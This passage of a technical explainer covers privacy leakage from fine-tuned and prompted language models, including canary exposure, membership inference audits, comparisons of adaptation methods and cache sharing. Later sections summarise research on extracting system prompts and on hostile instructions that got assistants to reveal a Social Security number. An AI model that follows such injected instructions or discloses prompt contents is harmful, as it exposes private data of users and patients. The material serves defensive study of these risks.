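A model that has learned nothing about the canary has an average exposure of about 1.44, not zero. The canary's rank is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so rank divided by the number of candidates behaves like a random fraction u between 0 and 1. Exposure is −log₂ u, or −ln u ÷ ln 2. The average of −ln u is 1, so the average exposure is 1 ÷ 0.693 = 1.44. Canaries that rank near the top by chance pull this average up. The median is 1, and Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, prefers it for that reason. He also shows how to turn exposure into a lower bound on epsilon, the measure of privacy used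 in differential privacy.

A test can use far fewer than a billion candidates. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) describes an audit of adapters with 20 canaries, such as invented network addresses, each repeated ten times among 3,000 real records. It ranks each canary against 100 variants in the same format. The highest possible exposure is therefore log₂ 101, or 6.7, so the clinic can't directly compare exposure scores from this test with scores from a test that uses a billion candidates. Repeating a canary ten times also makes it easier to detect than a letter that appears once.

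A secret can have high exposure even if the model doesn't output it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) measures recovery separately, by checking whether the generated text contains the code. In the random number test, the canary ranked first overall, but the most probable first digit was 0 and the canary began with 2, so a user who let the model finish the sentence could have missed it.

A team can use the results to set limits on its training data. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, meaning that about one in 1,000 candidates ranked above it, and they could not extract it.

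Canaries also let the clinic control how unusual the secret is. Random numbers approximate the worst case, while an invented but realistic letter is closer to the average case. But Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that real records may be more or less vulnerable than the canaries.

### Other ways an audit can mislead

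A weak attack can make a leaky model look safe. If the audit of GPT-2 had used only the loss, it would have found 5.5% of members instead of 82.6%. An audit therefore shows only the minimum leakage, and a better attack may find more. The clinic should run several attacks, since no single one is always the best. On Wikipedia text with Llama 2 7B, for example, SPV-MIA had a slightly higher AUC than the Error Zone score.

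Training the reference model on the test non-members can cause the opposite error. Suppose the audited model has memorised nothing and has a loss of 2.0 on every letter. The reference model has a loss of 2.0 on the members but 1.5 on the non-members, because it was trained on them. Comparing the two models' losses then separates members from non-members perfectly, even though the audited model leaks nothing. Lu and colleagues raise a similar concern about an earlier attack that used the test samples as reference data.

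Reusing the same data for many reference models can also exaggerate leakage. If each model trains on a random half of one dataset, the models share many records, so their results vary too little. Jälkö and colleagues show that this can halve the measured variance, which makes members and non-members look easier to tell apart than they are. By their formula, an attack with a true AUC of 0.69 would appear to have an AUC of 0.76.

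Ranking attacks by AUC alone can put them in the wrong order. On the medical conversations, Lu and colleagues found that an attack with a trained reference model had an AUC of 0.870, compared with 0.770 for an attack that used only the loss. But at a 1% false positive rate, the reference-model attack found only 1.2% of members, barely more than the 1% expected from guessing, while the loss attack found 4.2%.

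The true positive rate is still an average over all members, so it can hide the patients most at risk. Jälkö and colleagues cite work by Aerni and colleagues in which an attack found 4% of members on average at a 0.1% false positive rate, but identified one record 99.9% of the time. To find such records, the clinic would have to train many models with and without each letter. If that takes too much computation for all 10,000 letters, the clinic could start with the most unusual ones, such as those about rare diseases.

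## How much training data each trained method leaks

The same kind of audit can compare adaptation methods. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes an early comparison from 2022, in which Mireshghallah and colleagues used membership inference and canaries to test full fine-tuning, bottleneck adapters and output-layer tuning. At the same perplexity, output-layer tuning memorised the most, while the other two methods leaked less, in similar amounts. Training fewer weights did not consistently reduce leakage, even though it leaves less room to store the data.

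One possible reason is that the output layer can't change how the frozen layers below it process text, so training may lower the loss by fitting individual examples instead.

Later studies also tested LoRA and soft prompts. They mostly found that LoRA leaks less than full fine-tuning, but their results for soft prompts conflict. In several of these studies, some methods learned more from the training data than others, so a method may have leaked less because it learned less.

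### Text that models copy unprompted

Wang and Li studied what fine-tuned models write without a prompt. They fine-tuned four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, on scientific papers from 2023, which could not have been in GPT-2's pretraining data. Each model then wrote 1,000 texts, and Wang and Li used a plagiarism detector to search them for exact copies, paraphrases and reused ideas from the fine-tuning data.

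They also varied the number of copies of each example from one to 20, while keeping the dataset the same size. A dataset of 1,000 examples with two copies of each has only 500 different ones.

With full fine-tuning, models copied more when they were larger or trained on more duplicates. At 20 copies per example, the detector found paraphrases in more than half of the smallest model's texts. With LoRA and output-layer tuning, it found almost no copying at any model size or level of duplication.

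Wang and Li got a similar result with a looser test. They scored how close each generated text was in meaning to the nearest training example and treated 0.8 as a strong match. Full fine-tuning produced many texts above 0.8, and some close to 1.0 once the training data held at least five copies of each example. Most LoRA texts scored well below 0.8, even at 20 copies. Across six LoRA settings on the smallest GPT-2, with ranks from 4 to 32, the closest match scored between 0.68 and 0.75. On Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than five texts passed 0.8.

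These results seem to contradict the 2022 finding about the output layer. Wang and Li argue that the earlier membership attack missed a lot of memorised data. The 2022 figures could therefore all be too low, but this does not explain why output-layer tuning had the highest figure.

A better explanation is that the two studies measured different things. The 2022 tests started with a known record and measured the probability the model assigned to it. Wang and Li checked whether the model generated the record without being given it. Training can make a patient's letter far more probable than before, but still too improbable to appear in 1,000 generated texts. The methods were also not quite the same, because the "output-layer" models in the 2025 study had their last two transformer layers trained as well.

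It is also unclear whether the models had learned equally well. On medical conversations, Wang and Li measured performance with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a model's answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. GPT-2 scored 0.081 before this training. After training on 10,000 examples, it scored 0.084 with full fine-tuning, 0.082 with LoRA and 0.081 with output-layer tuning. These scores changed too little to show that LoRA learned the task as well as full fine-tuning did.

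In the tests on scientific papers, every method used a learning rate of 0.0002 for ten passes through the data. This rate is typical for LoRA but about ten times the usual rate for full fine-tuning, so it probably made the fully fine-tuned models memorise more of their training data.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA under a strong attack

Ilić and colleagues compared full fine-tuning and LoRA with their Error Zone attack, which starts with a known record. They trained three models on 10,000 passages of news from the XSum dataset:

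| Model | Method | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Full fine-tuning | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| | LoRA | 0.553 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Full fine-tuning | 0.998 | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| | LoRA | 0.835 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Full fine-tuning | 0.999 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| | LoRA | 0.840 | 17.6% | 4.3% |

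At a 1% false positive rate, LoRA reduced the share of training examples that membership inference attacks identified, compared with full fine-tuning, by a factor of 55 on GPT-2, 13 on GPT-2 XL and 6 on Llama 2. The factor was smaller on the larger models because LoRA leaked more on them, while full fine-tuning was already near the maximum of 100%.

The factor of 55 may be due more to the training than to LoRA. The attack on GPT-2 with LoRA did little better than guessing, which would also happen if the adapter had hardly learned the task. Ilić and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, but they do not report those losses or any task scores, so readers cannot check whether the two methods performed equally well.

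One reason for doubt is that both methods used a learning rate of 0.0001, which is about five times the conventional rate for full fine-tuning and half the conventional rate for LoRA. Multiplied by LoRA's scaling factor of 2, the rate is 0.0002, while the best values in the two tuning studies discussed earlier were 0.0005 and 0.0008. Ilić and colleagues also tried only one LoRA setting, with rank 16.

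LoRA's leakage also varied widely with the data. With the same settings on Llama 2, the attack found 9.4% of members on Wikipedia text and 46.7% on a different news dataset, AG News. It found 39.4% on AG News when the small GPT-2 was fully fine-tuned, so a large model trained with LoRA can leak more than a small model after full fine-tuning.

LoRA can leak information about its training data even when it is trained to avoid overfitting. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) chose LoRA settings for Llama 2 that avoided overfitting, then tried 15 membership inference attacks. The attacks reached AUCs of 0.765 on news, 0.721 on conversations with an assistant and 0.775 on medical exam questions. Wen and colleagues had earlier reported that LoRA resisted membership inference, but they had tried only one attack.

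Ran and colleagues found that comparing the adapted model with its base model consistently made attacks stronger, and that other reference models worked less well. This is a particular problem for anyone who publishes a LoRA adapter, because the adapter's files or description normally name the base model, so an attacker can download the best reference.

### Soft prompts with almost no measured leakage

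Hou and colleagues compared output-layer tuning, LoRA and three kinds of soft prompt on Llama 2 7B. The table gives the AUC of the simple loss attack after five passes through the data:

| Data | Output layer | LoRA | Prefix tuning | Prompt tuning | P-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from data | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
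| News summaries | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Output-layer tuning leaked most on all three datasets, as in the 2022 study. On two of them, the attack on soft prompts did little better than guessing. Three other attacks showed the same pattern. Memorisation may not fully explain the slightly higher figures for the task of writing sentences from data, because the non-members came from the dataset's official test set rather than from a random split.

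Hou and colleagues also ran the loss attack on models of different sizes, using the Wikipedia text. In their table, the AUC for full fine-tuning rose from 0.60 on the smallest GPT-2 to 0.99 on GPT-2 XL, and was 1.00 on Llama 2 7B. One passage in the paper gives 0.89 and 0.98 for the two GPT-2 models, but another passage supports the table.

LoRA scored between 0.48 and 0.49 on all four GPT-2 models and on Llama 3 1B, but 0.79 on Llama 2 7B. A low learning rate is a more likely cause of the low scores than the one Hou and colleagues suggest, which is that the smaller adapters had too few weights to memorise the data. The study used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method, and multiplying that by LoRA's scaling factor of 2 gives only 0.0001. A rank-16 adapter on the two attention matrices they chose has about 4.9 million weights in GPT-2 XL, which should be plenty for a dataset of this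 size.

Leakage also depends on which layers the adapter is attached to. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, the loss attack's AUC on Wikipedia text was 0.55 with LoRA on the attention layers, 0.58 on the projection layers and 0.62 on both. In the main comparison, attention-only LoRA on the same model and data gave an AUC of 0.79, and Hou and colleagues do not explain the difference. The order is more trustworthy than the exact values because it was the same on the other dataset tested. The model may also have learned more when more of it was adapted, but Hou and colleagues do not report perplexity for this test.

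### Prefix tuning that leaks like full fine-tuning

A newer study by Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about prefix tuning. They mainly studied training with differential privacy, but they also used every method to train models without it. For each method, they searched for a learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the training data that would give a validation loss similar to that of the other methods.

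The main model was Pythia 1B, whose pretraining data is public. These results are for a dataset of chat conversations and their summaries. Before training, the model's loss was 2.747. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a generated text shares with the reference text, and higher is better.

| Method | Weights trained | Validation loss | ROUGE-1 | AUC, compared with base model | AUC, with a trained reference model |
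|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 billion | 2.251 | 44.3 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Output layer | 100 million | 2.354 | 31.3 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Prefix tuning | 130 million | 2.311 | 43.1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 million | 2.313 | 44.0 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

Prefix tuning and LoRA ended with almost the same loss, and LoRA's ROUGE-1 score was slightly higher. Yet the attack that used the base model identified members of the training set well after prefix tuning and did no better than guessing after LoRA. Output-layer tuning was the worst choice here, with the lowest ROUGE-1 score and the highest AUC for this attack.

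The last column comes from RMIA, the attack that ranks a record's score against those of other records. Its reference model was trained the same way as the audited model, but on a different part of the data. Marek and colleagues describe an attacker who knows exactly how the data was split, but don't say whether the reference model trained on the test's non-members. If it did, the figures exaggerate the leakage. Using the untouched base model as the reference avoids this problem, and prefix tuning still leaked heavily.

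Marek and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other datasets. With the trained reference model, all four methods had an AUC of 1.00 on every one of them. The comparison with the base model shows more variation. The last column of this table gives the change in LoRA's validation loss, where a negative number means that training helped:

| Data | Full fine-tuning | Output layer | Prefix tuning | LoRA | Change in LoRA's loss |
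|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.51 | −0.434 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.82 | −0.154 |
| Books not used in pretraining | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.060 |
| Books used in pretraining | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | −0.018 |
| Emails | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | +0.006 |
| Program code | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 | +0.019 |

LoRA leaked the least data on the datasets where training improved the model most. The books, emails and code came from the same sources as the pretraining data, so the model already predicted such text well. Further training could add little general skill, but the model could still memorise individual passages. On program code, all four methods ended with a higher validation loss than the base model, so training leaked data and also made the model worse at predicting unseen code.

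The methods ranked differently when tested with canaries. Marek and colleagues put a string of ten random tokens in front of 1% of the training examples and compared each string with 256 alternatives. The highest possible exposure was about 8, and a model that had memorised nothing would average 1.44. On the chat summaries and German Wikipedia, exposure averaged 6.7 for prefix tuning, 6.3 for full fine-tuning, 3.2 for output-layer tuning and 2.6 for LoRA.

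Output-layer tuning did much better on canaries than on membership inference, so a team should not rely on one type of test. Both tests found heavy leakage with prefix tuning. The paper's discussion at one point calls prefix tuning the least vulnerable method to extraction, but these figures and the paper's results section show the opposite.

### Why the soft prompt results differ

Attack strength explains part of the disagreement. Hou and colleagues used four simple attacks, which can miss much of the leakage. When Ilić and colleagues attacked Llama 2 fine-tuned with LoRA on AG News, the loss attack found 1.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, while the Error Zone attack found 46.7%. Attacks are also still improving. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026) replaced hand-designed scores with a classifier trained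 on many fine-tuned models to recognise memorisation.

But a weak attack can't be the whole explanation, because the same simple attack failed in one study of soft prompts and worked in the other. Both studies used Min-K%, which uses only the least probable tokens in a record. Against prefix tuning, its AUC was 0.46 to 0.50 in the tests by Hou and colleagues and 0.65 to 0.84 in those by Marek and colleagues, so the models themselves must have differed.

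One difference was that Hou and colleagues used a prefix of five positions, while Marek and colleagues used 64. The 130 million weights in the newer study are far more than a 64-position prefix needs. Pythia 1B has 16 layers and works with lists of 2,048 numbers, so the finished prefix contains 64 × 2 × 16 × 2,048 numbers, or about 4.2 million. The remaining weights probably belong to a helper network that produces the prefix during training, as in P-tuning.

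A rough calculation shows how size could limit leakage. It uses the earlier estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per trained weight. Hou and colleagues trained on 22,335 passages of Wikipedia text, so each method had this much room per passage on Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Trained numbers | Room per passage | AUC of the loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7 billion | 630,000 bits | 1.00 |
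| Output layer | 131 million | 12,000 bits | 0.89 |
| LoRA, rank 16, two attention matrices | 8.4 million | 750 bits | 0.79 |
| Prefix tuning, 5 positions | 1.3 million | 120 bits | 0.48 |
| P-tuning, 20 vectors | 82,000 | 7 bits | 0.49 |
| Prompt tuning, 8 vectors | 33,000 | 3 bits | 0.48 |

To let an attacker find every member with only 1% false positives, a model must store at least log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, about each one. By this estimate, the eight-vector soft prompt was too small for any attack to do this. The protection comes from combining a small soft prompt with a large dataset, so a clinic with few records would lose it. With only 500 patient letters, the same soft prompt would have room for about 130 bits per letter.

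The five-position prefix probably leaked so little because it had not learned much. Its perplexity was the worst of the five methods on every dataset and was still falling slowly during training, which suggests that the shared learning rate of 0.00005 was too low. Marek and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.005. Limited capacity does not explain the low leakage, since the prefix had about 120 bits per passage.

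Hou and colleagues offer another explanation, based on Petrov and colleagues' proof that a prefix only adds a bias to an attention layer's output. They argue that this bias shifts all inputs in a similar way and does little to separate members from non-members. This does not protect against leakage in general, because in the newer results a longer, better-trained prefix separated the two groups very well.

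The evidence that prompt tuning and P-tuning leak little is harder to dismiss. On Wikipedia text, P-tuning had a lower perplexity than LoRA and also leaked less, so its lower leakage can't be merely the result of learning less. LoRA may have been trained past its best point by then, since its perplexity on new text fell for the first few passes and later rose. Marek and colleagues did not test prompt tuning or P-tuning, so the evidence that these methods are safe still depends on four simple attacks.

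### How much protection comes from the method

The results on chat summaries are the clearest evidence that LoRA itself protects data. LoRA and prefix tuning lowered the validation loss by almost the same amount, but only LoRA prevented an attacker with the base model from identifying members. Prefix tuning may have leaked more partly because a new prefix disrupts the model. Adding an untrained prefix raised the loss from 2.747 to 3.161, so training had to reverse this increase before it could improve on the base model. The extra training may have given prefix tuning more opportunity to memorise the data.

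Full fine-tuning is a less even comparison because it lowered the loss by 0.496, compared with 0.434 for LoRA. That 14% larger drop seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between full fine-tuning's AUC of 0.94 and LoRA's 0.51. But LoRA's advantage shrank considerably when the attacker had a trained reference model, and it nearly disappeared on the emails and on the books from the pretraining data.

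Marek and colleagues tested eight other models as well. The table shows the AUC with a trained reference model, averaged over the chat summaries and German Wikipedia:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Output layer | Prefix tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Pythia 410M | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
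| Pythia 1.4B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Full fine-tuning and output-layer tuning leaked heavily on every model, while leakage from LoRA and prefix tuning ranged from slight to almost complete. Some of the low figures come from models that learned very little. On the chat summaries, for example, GPT-Neo 1.3B with prefix tuning had an AUC of 0.50, but its validation loss was 4.154, compared with 2.494 after full fine-tuning.

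Even a similar validation loss does not guarantee a fair comparison. On the chat summaries, Pythia 1.4B ended with a loss of 2.677 and an AUC of 0.53 with LoRA, and a loss of 2.779 and an AUC of 1.00 with full fine-tuning. A loss of about 2.7 can come from a model that has barely started to learn, or from one that has trained past its lowest validation loss and is now memorising. The LoRA adapter seems to have barely started to learn, since another run brought its loss down to 2.362. Its AUC rose to 0.79 in that run, even though the run used differential privacy.

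The evidence does not show exactly how much of a method's lower leakage comes from the method itself and how much from learning less. LoRA itself seems to protect training data when it has learned a task well and training stops before it overfits, but the factor of 55 on GPT-2 is a poor guide to how much. The very low leakage of short prefixes seems to come mostly from learning less. Output-layer tuning trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, but the studies that started with known records give no reason to expect it to protect training data.

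How a team trains can matter as much as which method it chooses:

- **Number of passes.** In one test by Ilić and colleagues, GPT-2 XL leaked heavily after a single pass of full fine-tuning, with 54.1% of members found at a 1% false positive rate. After three passes, the figure was 90.2%.
- **Amount of data.** With LoRA on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, the Error Zone attack's AUC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training passages to 0.724 with 250,000.
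- **Dropout.** This setting randomly switches off part of the adapter's input during training. Ran and colleagues found that it reduced leakage from LoRA without making the model much less useful, as did leaving certain layers out of the training. Another common setting, weight decay, did not achieve this. Wang and Li also found that dropout made LoRA models' texts less similar to the training data.

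A clinic choosing between methods should therefore tune each one properly, stop training when the validation loss is lowest and audit the models with the same strong attacks. If a LoRA adapter then performs as well as full fine-tuning and leaks less, the clinic has a good reason to choose it. If it leaks less but performs worse, the clinic should compare it with a fully fine-tuned model whose training was stopped earlier.

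## Private data placed in prompts

A clinic could avoid training and instead put a few patient letters in the prompt as examples. No weights would change, but the letters would be in the model's input for every query, so any answer could depend on them or repeat them.

Private text can also enter a prompt through system prompts and retrieved documents. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before every user's message, may contain business rules or customer details. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search tool finds documents related to the question and adds them to the prompt. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the model receives the documents, the question and often a system prompt as one combined input.

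Retrieval often adds more text to the prompt than the question needs. In an example from *RAGLeak* (2026), a user asked for the dates of a golf championship. The search tool retrieved an email that also contained several email addresses, a physical address and phone numbers. The normal answer gave only the dates, but the model had the other details in its input.

### Four examples in a prompt

In the same 2023 study that tested backdoors, Wen and colleagues compared how much prompts, LoRA and soft prompts leak. They adapted GPT-2 XL to sort encyclopedia entries from the DBPedia dataset into 14 categories, and chose the amount of training data so that all three methods had similar accuracy. They then ran the simple loss attack:

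| Method | Examples used | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 4 | 52.0% (± 23.7) |
| LoRA | 300 | 1.0% (± 0.7) |
| Soft prompt | 800 | 1.1% (± 0.4) |

The attack on LoRA and soft prompts did no better than guessing. With in-context learning, when the attacker sent an entry already in the prompt, the model could copy its label and so gave the correct label an unusually high probability. Each example also has more influence when there are only four, and prompts with eight examples leaked less. Results were similar on the other models and datasets.

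The large spread for in-context learning is about what chance would produce with only four members. If the attack had a 52% chance of finding each one independently, the standard deviation would be √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 4) = 0.25, or 25 points.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of the trained methods, because the loss attack can miss most of what they leak, as the Error Zone results for LoRA showed. A prompt also puts fewer people at risk. An attacker who finds half of the four examples in a prompt exposes two people, while one who finds 5% of 300 training examples exposes 15.

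### Attacks that see only text

GPT-2 XL is an old model, and the attacker in that test could see the probability of each label. Many services return only text, but this does not remove the risk. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that need no probabilities. One gives the model the first three words of a sentence and checks how closely its continuation matches the rest. Another repeatedly gives the model a wrong label for a sentence and counts the repetitions before the model outputs that label, which takes longer if the prompt contained the sentence with its original label.

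When GPT-3.5's prompt contained one example, the best attack was more than 80% accurate at detecting whether a given example was in the prompt, compared with 50% for random guessing. Attacks were less accurate when the prompt contained more examples. In a test with six, accuracy was about 64% for the first example and 61% for the third, so putting a sensitive example in the middle of the prompt gives little protection. Newer versions of GPT-3.5 were not consistently safer than older ones.

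Later models also leak information from their prompts. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5. Each trial added a canary to the examples in the prompt with a probability of 50%, then tried to tell from the answer whether it was there. The paper also tested two kinds of protective instruction, and a filter in which GPT-5 checked each answer for leaked information.

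The filter stopped an ordinary attack that tried to make the model ignore its instructions and reveal private data. But the canary test still showed full leakage on all three models, with every defence. The test counted as leakage any case where the model gave one answer when the canary was present and a different one when it was absent, and neither answer had to look private. This was a worst-case test, because the testers knew the canary and chose it to be easy to recognise, so it does not show that an outsider could recover an unknown patient's letter.

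### When the question selects the examples

Many services fill a prompt with the examples from a collection that are most similar to the user's question, so an attacker can bring a record into the prompt by asking about it. If a service instead picks one example at random from 11,000, a given record appears in about one prompt in 11,000, rather than in every prompt, as it would if the prompt were fixed.

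Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, tested membership using only the model's text answers. Their attacker sends a question with only the beginning of the document it refers to. If the service retrieves the full document as an example, the model may answer correctly even though the attacker left out the relevant part.

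On questions about news articles, this attack found 26.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate with a Gemma model of 2 billion weights, and 36.3% with Pythia 1.4B. The attacker had access only to paraphrases of the articles. The attack was weaker on a Gemma model with 7 billion weights. It also needs many queries per record.

One defence is to ask the model the same question several times with different examples, then have it write a final answer from the most common words in its replies. In most of the tests, this cut the share of members found, by up to a factor of five.

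### Secrets that affect ordinary answers

A model can leak a secret without stating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models by putting a random number in their prompts and telling them never to reveal it. All eight refused direct requests. The researchers then gave them unrelated tasks, such as listing numbers of the same length, and trained a small model to guess the secret from the answers.

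They recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered 82% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. With eight digits, the best result was to get 41% of individual digits correct, compared with 10% for guessing.

The likely reason is that the models avoided the number they had to protect. If a model writes 1,000 random numbers from 00 to 99 but never the secret, every other number should appear about ten times, so the missing one stands out. Real models produce some numbers more often than others, so the attacker first has to learn how the same model behaves with known secrets.

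A stronger warning can make a secret easier to find. On Claude Opus 4.6, the attack did no better than guessing when a short instruction said to keep the number private, but it recovered 64.3% of the digits when the instruction was long and emphatic. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily regardless of the wording.

The attack works only if the attacker knows the length of the secret, and open-ended tasks revealed almost nothing. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, did not leak secrets of four or more digits. The attack was also much weaker on ordinary personal facts, such as a health condition. It detected 14.0% of the facts in one user's profile from routine answers by Claude Opus 4.6, at a 2.4% false positive rate. A model that only looked for explicit mentions detected 8.2% of the facts.

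Assistants that read messages from outsiders face a more serious risk, because a message can contain hostile instructions. Fairoze and colleagues never got a personal assistant to reveal a full US Social Security number by asking directly, but hostile instructions extracted it in 52 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Recovering system prompts

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tries different ways of getting a model to describe its system prompt. They report success on all 41 commercial models they tested, but they counted an attempt as successful if the model described its instructions consistently, whether or not the description was accurate. Eleven models named the wrong developer. Only 2% of the results were word for word, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general guidelines, which a model could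 also have learned in training.

Tests with known prompts are more informative. Zheng and colleagues measured how close the recovered text was in meaning to the real prompt, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.872 for Gemini CLI, a coding assistant whose real prompt is public. They also gave four leading models test prompts with different defences:

| Defence in the system prompt | Average similarity |
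|---|---|
| None | 0.719 |
| A simple instruction not to reveal it | 0.676 |
| A detailed description of known attacks | 0.587 |

These scores measure similarity, not the share of the prompt recovered, and similarity measures can mislead. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read a user's calendar. A false copy telling the agent to refuse scored 84 out of 100 for word overlap, while a copy with roughly the right meaning in different words scored 27.

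Their tests also suggest that some deployed assistants are harder to attack than simple chatbots. An existing attack did worse as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000 and became more structured, and when the service hid the model's reasoning and returned only the final answer. But their own attack, which reconstructs a prompt section by section, recovered prompts more accurately than earlier methods from a chatbot and from agents that operate phones and computers.

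Changing the wording of a system prompt can help protect it from extraction. *PSM* (2025) describes a tool that searches for a short protective text to append to the prompt. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) found that small changes in wording made prompts harder to extract, but models that refused direct requests could still leak their prompts when asked for output in a structured format. A company should therefore assume that users may be able to read its system prompt, and keep passwords and customer records out of it.

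### What the host stores

Private data in a prompt can also leak to other customers of the same host. Many hosts keep a prompt's keys and values in a cache, so a later request that starts with the same text usually gets a faster reply. If customers share a cache, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send the guess and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent the same text. The attacker could in principle reconstruct more of the prompt by extending correct guesses.

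Gu, Li and colleagues (February 2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, reported that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between all their users. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no cache sharing between customers who connected to them directly.

Customers shared a cache again when they went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many hosts. OpenRouter used its own account with each host, so the host treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one. On Groq, every request that began with another customer's text used the cache, compared with 4.8% on OpenAI. On Fireworks, the average time to the first token fell from 0.428 to 0.386 seconds. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own account keys for the host.

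Fahey used random text and one model per host, and did not reconstruct anyone's prompt. OpenRouter may have changed its system since. A company that uses any gateway should either use its own keys or ask whether the gateway keeps customers' caches separate.

Hosts may also keep prompts and answers in logs, for example to investigate errors or abuse. The retention period depends on the service and the contract. Before sending patient letters, the clinic should check how long the host keeps logs, who can read them and whether the host may use them for training.

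### Limiting what reaches the model

Removing names and addresses from prompts or training data reduces the harm from a leak, but it does not make the text anonymous. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (2026) cites research in which language models inferred personal details from seemingly harmless text. For example, a medical letter can identify a patient without naming them if it mentions that they are the only vet in a village.

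Prompts allow a stronger protection, which is to choose the data separately for each user. If the clinic's assistant is given only a patient's own letters when it answers that patient, it has no other patient's letters to reveal. An adapter trained on everyone's letters can't separate patients this way, because all users get the same weights. To get the same protection, the clinic would need a separate adapter for each patient.

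A retrieval system should check permissions before it searches, so that it searches only documents the user may open. Telling the model to keep the other documents secret protects them much less, as the tests of protective instructions showed. Permission checks are not enough when an assistant writes to other people. For example, a patient may read their own letter, but an assistant replying to the patient's employer should not have that letter in its prompt.

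A team that combines prompting with fine-tuning needs to test the two together. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data, such as customer support conversations, can make a model worse at protecting private information in its prompt. Standard evaluations did not detect the change. Putting up to 256 examples of very proactive assistance in the prompt did not have the same effect.

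None of these measures puts a mathematical limit on what the examples in a prompt can reveal. That requires differential privacy, which researchers have also applied to in-context learning.

### Deleting a record

If a patient asks the clinic to delete a letter, the work depends on where the letter went:

| Where the letter was used | What the clinic has to do |
|---|---|
| Written prompt | Delete the text, which takes effect at the next query |
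| Retrieval collection | Delete the document, its search index entry and any copies or summaries |
| Soft prompt or adapter | Delete the trained file and train a new one without the letter |
| Full fine-tuning | Return to the base model and repeat the training without the letter |
| Host's caches and logs | Ask the host to delete them, or wait until they expire |

Copies of the letter may also remain elsewhere, such as in saved conversations where the assistant quoted it. If the clinic later trains a model on those conversations, the letter will affect the weights after all.

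The clinic can make retraining easier by keeping the original data and settings, and by training a separate adapter for each department so that a deletion affects only one of them. Separate adapters help only if the clinic keeps them unmerged. After retraining, the clinic also has to delete the old adapter and its backups, since anyone with a copy can run the same attacks on it.

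## Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy adds randomness to training so that the same model would be almost as likely to result if any one record were left out. This limits what any attack can reveal about that record, including attacks not yet invented, whereas an audit can find only the leaks that its own attacks detect.

Suppose the clinic could train on its letters with or without one particular letter. Training satisfies differential privacy with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every possible set S of finished models,

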